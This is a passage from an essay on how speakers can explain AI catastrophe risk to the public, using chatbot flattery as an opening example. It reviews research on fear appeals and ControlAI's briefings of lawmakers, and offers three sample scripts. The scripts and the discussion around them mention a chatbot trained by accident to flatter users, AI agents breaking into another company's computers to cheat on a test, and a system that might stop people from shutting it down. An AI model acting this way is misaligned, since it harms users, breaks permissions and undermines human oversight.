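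These results suggest that a speaker should say "my best estimate is 15%, and I could defend anything from 5% to 40%" instead of "nobody really knows". He should give the best estimate as well as the range. In another experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Including this wide range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the range alone did.

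The experiments all concerned facts that somebody could measure, whereas an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a forecast about something that has never happened. Listeners may reasonably ask where the 5% and the 40% came from. If the speaker is relying only on his own judgement, he should admit that too, since a precise range can make a guess look like a measurement.

### Frightening people and giving them something to do

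Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether to frighten people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that opponents of fear appeals say these messages make people defensive and rarely work, while supporters say they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

According to the extended parallel process model, an influential theory, people's response to a frightening message depends on whether they think they can do anything about the threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) explains that, in this model, a frightened person who believes that an action would work, and that she could take it, concentrates on reducing the danger. Otherwise, she tries to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message.

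*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

AI is a harder case because a listener can get vaccinated in an afternoon but can't protect herself from a system that a company is building on another continent. A speaker can ask her to write to her representative about a specific law, which is easy but might achieve very little, and he shouldn't promise more than that. But if he describes human extinction and suggests no action, the model predicts that some listeners will decide the danger can't be real.

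Flattery could make this problem worse by suggesting the wrong action. A listener can reject a chatbot's praise, ask it for criticism or stop using it, but none of these reduces the risk of catastrophe. The speaker needs to suggest an action that addresses that risk instead.

### Building up or saying it at once

The staged strategy starts from problems that people already recognize and asks them to accept a little more each time. A First Look, a communication theory textbook, supports this strategy. It recommends choosing a message at the edge of what an audience will accept, and describes persuasion as a gradual process of small movements.

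*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that many people find extinction from AI too hard to act on, for the reasons that Trippenbach and his colleagues proposed. It also cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while talk of existential risk increased. But the survey doesn't show that this talk caused the fall. People may have become less worried because they had got used to chatbots, and concern might have fallen further without such talk.

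The direct strategy is to state the catastrophic claim immediately. Nate Soares defends it in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He argues that listeners are very good at picking up social cues, so they will treat a worry about extinction as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats extinction as an obvious and serious threat. He also suggests that listeners become suspicious when someone talks about anything other than the speaker's main concern, which would count against opening with chatbot flattery.

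Soares suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for a prediction that their audience will react badly. This is plausible, and a speaker can easily test it by being blunt and seeing how the audience reacts. But Soares relies on experience rather than experiments, and even some people who share his concerns doubt that a confident manner makes much difference with elected officials.

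The best-known attempt at the direct strategy is by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked them to support a public statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 of ControlAI's initial briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. Most of the others came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that her briefings up to May 2025 were cross-party.

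ControlAI has achieved impressive results for a small group. In *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, Andrea claims that it briefed parliamentarians more than 200 times in just over a year, and that more than 110 British lawmakers recognize superintelligence as a national security threat. The report also credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges this success but argues for a different opening. ControlAI also drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament, though Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

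These figures show that a speaker can talk to politicians about extinction without being dismissed. They don't show that the direct strategy works better than a staged one, because ControlAI did not give any lawmakers a gentler briefing for comparison. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, usually with two people from ControlAI, and some may already have been worried. Signing a statement is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a restrictive law. To provide a baseline, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the group's recruitment of supporters with that of other campaigns, taking into account their staff and starting advantages. This comparison is more informative than ControlAI's numbers alone, but bluntness was not the only difference between the campaigns.

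ControlAI's meetings also differed from most talks because the lawmakers could do something about the risk, and the people briefing them asked them to do it. Under the extended parallel process model, a frightening message should work relatively well on such an audience. It might work much less well on people at a public library talk, who can't introduce a bill.

The staged strategy has no comparable record of winning over lawmakers. Its closest test was in Engagious's focus groups, where a script that built up from familiar problems failed to make catastrophe convincing until it included the Hugging Face story. There is no good evidence that either strategy beats the other, and the most useful finding may be that both need strong evidence in the middle.

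### When listeners feel tricked

Suppose a talk is titled "Why does your chatbot flatter you?" People come because they find ChatGPT's compliments annoying and want to know how to stop them. Ten minutes in, the speaker says that AI may kill everyone. Some of the audience will feel that he got them into the room under false pretences.

Listeners who accuse the speaker of bait and switch may mean that he hid his subject, or that he treated their agreement about a small matter as agreement about a large one. A better title would fix the first problem but not the second. If he has shown only that flattery is irritating, listeners are right to object when he counts their agreement as support for a claim about extinction.

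Announcing the subject early can make an audience harder to persuade. Macmillan, in a social psychology textbook, reports that people are less convinced when they know beforehand that someone intends to persuade them. *Who do we follow online* (2025) likewise explains that people who notice an attempt at persuasion may feel manipulated and resist. A speaker who begins "I'm going to convince you that AI could kill us all" gives the audience time to prepare objections.

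An audience that first hears about extinction ten minutes into a talk will notice that the speaker is trying to persuade them and that he concealed it. He is probably better off saying at the start where the talk is going and why he has chosen such a mild example. He can do this without announcing that he will change anyone's mind. For example, he could say, "I'll end with a claim that many of you will find extreme, and you can decide whether the steps hold up." This tells people the subject and leaves the judgement to them. It may persuade fewer of them on the night, but that could be worthwhile if more of them would come back.

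### Three versions of the same explanation

In the invented scripts below, bold marks the places where the stakes rise most. This one starts with flattery and extrapolates the harm:

> In April 2025, ChatGPT told a man that his plan to sell "shit on a stick" was genius. That's funny, but chatbots have also encouraged people who were losing touch with reality. **One woman came to believe that a chatbot could put her in touch with her dead brother.** Hundreds of millions of people use these systems, and the systems get more powerful every year. **If AI can do this to us now, imagine what it will do when it's smarter than we are. It could wipe us out.**

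The step from a joke to a delusion has some support, because doctors have published the woman's case, though a well-informed listener could object that the chatbot may not have caused her delusion. The only support for the step from a delusion to extinction is the claim that AI is getting more powerful. Listeners could reply that a more powerful chatbot might be better at recognizing when someone is ill, or that a system that depends on people's approval has little reason to kill them. When the speaker says "imagine", he leaves the audience to supply the missing part of the argument. If he stopped at millions of people getting bad advice, he would have a reasonable argument, but only for better chatbots.

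The next version also starts with flattery, but infers a control failure from it:

> In April 2025, ChatGPT told a man that his plan to sell "shit on a stick" was genius. I'm starting there because I think AI could one day kill everyone, and this example helps explain why. Flattery won't kill us, but OpenAI trained it into ChatGPT by mistake, against its own rules, and found out only after the public was using it. In July 2026, more capable OpenAI systems broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test. Nobody told them to do that either. People shut them down, but a much more capable system might be able to stop us from shutting it down. Researchers disagree about how likely that is and how much warning we would get.

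The speaker brings up extinction in the second sentence, before he has given any reason to expect it. Some listeners will stop taking him seriously at that point. The others know what he is going to argue, and he has told them that flattery isn't the danger.

The break-in is evidence for the speaker's step from flattery to serious misconduct. A listener may object that the test conditions were unusual, and the speaker should concede this. The incident shows that agents can commit such misconduct, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

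The last step has the least support, and a careful listener is most likely to stop there. Like Barnett and his co-authors, she may think companies will correct each problem as it appears. The speaker's "might" and his closing sentence are honest, but in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, verbal hedges of this kind reduced trust. He could replace both with his own estimate and a range.

The third version puts catastrophe first and uses flattery as an illustration:

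> AI companies are trying to build systems that are more capable than people at nearly everything. **If they succeed before anyone knows how to control such systems, everyone could die.** My best estimate of the chance is 15%, and I could defend anything from 5% to 40%. Developers already have trouble controlling weaker systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test. OpenAI had also forbidden ChatGPT to flatter users, and then accidentally trained it to do so. I'd like you to ask your representative to support outside inspections of the most capable systems.

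Nearly all of the rise in stakes happens in the second sentence, before the speaker has given a reason for it. For a few seconds he has only his reputation to rely on, so this version suits a speaker the audience already trusts. Nobody can accuse him of hiding his subject. The most likely objection is "How would software kill anyone?" None of the three versions answers it, but here it comes up at once and may distract people from everything that follows.

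Flattery may come as an anticlimax straight after a break-in. The example shows listeners that the problem also affects a product they use, but the explanation would lose little without it. In the version where the speaker infers a control failure, the speaker would have to rewrite the whole first half to remove the flattery.

### Some practical rules

The table gives rules for a speaker who does want to open with chatbot flattery. "Tested" means someone has tried the rule, or something close to it, in messages or questions about AI or extinction. None of the tests involved a talk that opened with flattery.

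| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the destination early | Conjecture | Avoids the charge of bait and switch, but people resist persuasion they can see coming |
| Say what the example does not show | Borrowed | Speakers gain credibility when they argue against their own interests |
| Put a more serious real case between flattery and catastrophe | Tested, weakly | The Hugging Face story in the Engagious focus groups |
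| Compare the sizes of the harms side by side | Tested, with mixed results | Surveys about extinction and smaller disasters |
| State expert disagreement, with numbers where possible | Borrowed | Ranges in reports about unemployment, migration and COVID-19 |
| Offer something effective to do | Borrowed | Theory and research on health campaigns |

The intermediate case has to be serious and also introduce the question the speaker wants to discuss, which is whether people can control AI agents. The Hugging Face break-in is less grave than a teenager's death, but it leads listeners towards that question.

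To compare the size of the two harms, a speaker might say that OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after about four days, but that after extinction nobody would be left to reverse the mistake. This contrast is about whether people can recover, much like the reminder that changed answers in the surveys by Schubert and his colleagues. Merely contrasting a few annoyed users with eight billion deaths is more likely to make extinction sound absurd.

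If the speaker says only that experts disagree, listeners may conclude that they can ignore the subject until the experts agree. He should say what the disagreement is about, such as whether developers will have time to correct a dangerous system. Quoting a number can lower listeners' own estimates of the risk, as the experts' 5% may have done in the AI Impacts poll.

A two-minute explanation has no room for all six rules. The quickest to follow is saying what the example doesn't show, because "flattery won't kill us" takes about two seconds to say. The intermediate case takes longer, but a speaker who leaves it out has to jump straight from an annoying chatbot to the end of humanity.

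### When to leave flattery out

A speaker doesn't need to open with a familiar example when the audience has come to hear about catastrophe, as at the Harvard event, or when meeting a lawmaker who has half an hour and has read the briefing note. Discussing ChatGPT's compliments would leave less time to discuss whether people could stop a dangerous system, which is the weakest part of the argument and the one an intelligent listener will ask about.

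Flattery is also the wrong example if the speaker is mainly worried about people using AI to do harm. A system that helps a terrorist with a biological weapon is doing what he asks. Opening with flattery, which the chatbot's developers didn't want, would lead the audience to expect a talk about a different risk.

Some audiences won't recognize the problem. People who rarely use chatbots will have to take the speaker's word for it, and people who use recent ones may say that theirs argues with them. He would then have to spend his first few minutes proving that a mild fault exists. He should leave out the comic version if the audience includes people whose relatives have become ill or died after long conversations with a chatbot.

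The speaker should sometimes leave out catastrophic risk. If a school invites him to explain why chatbots agree with teenagers, he can cover how training rewards approval, what Cheng and her colleagues found, and how to ask for honest criticism. He can take questions afterwards about what this might mean for the future of humanity.
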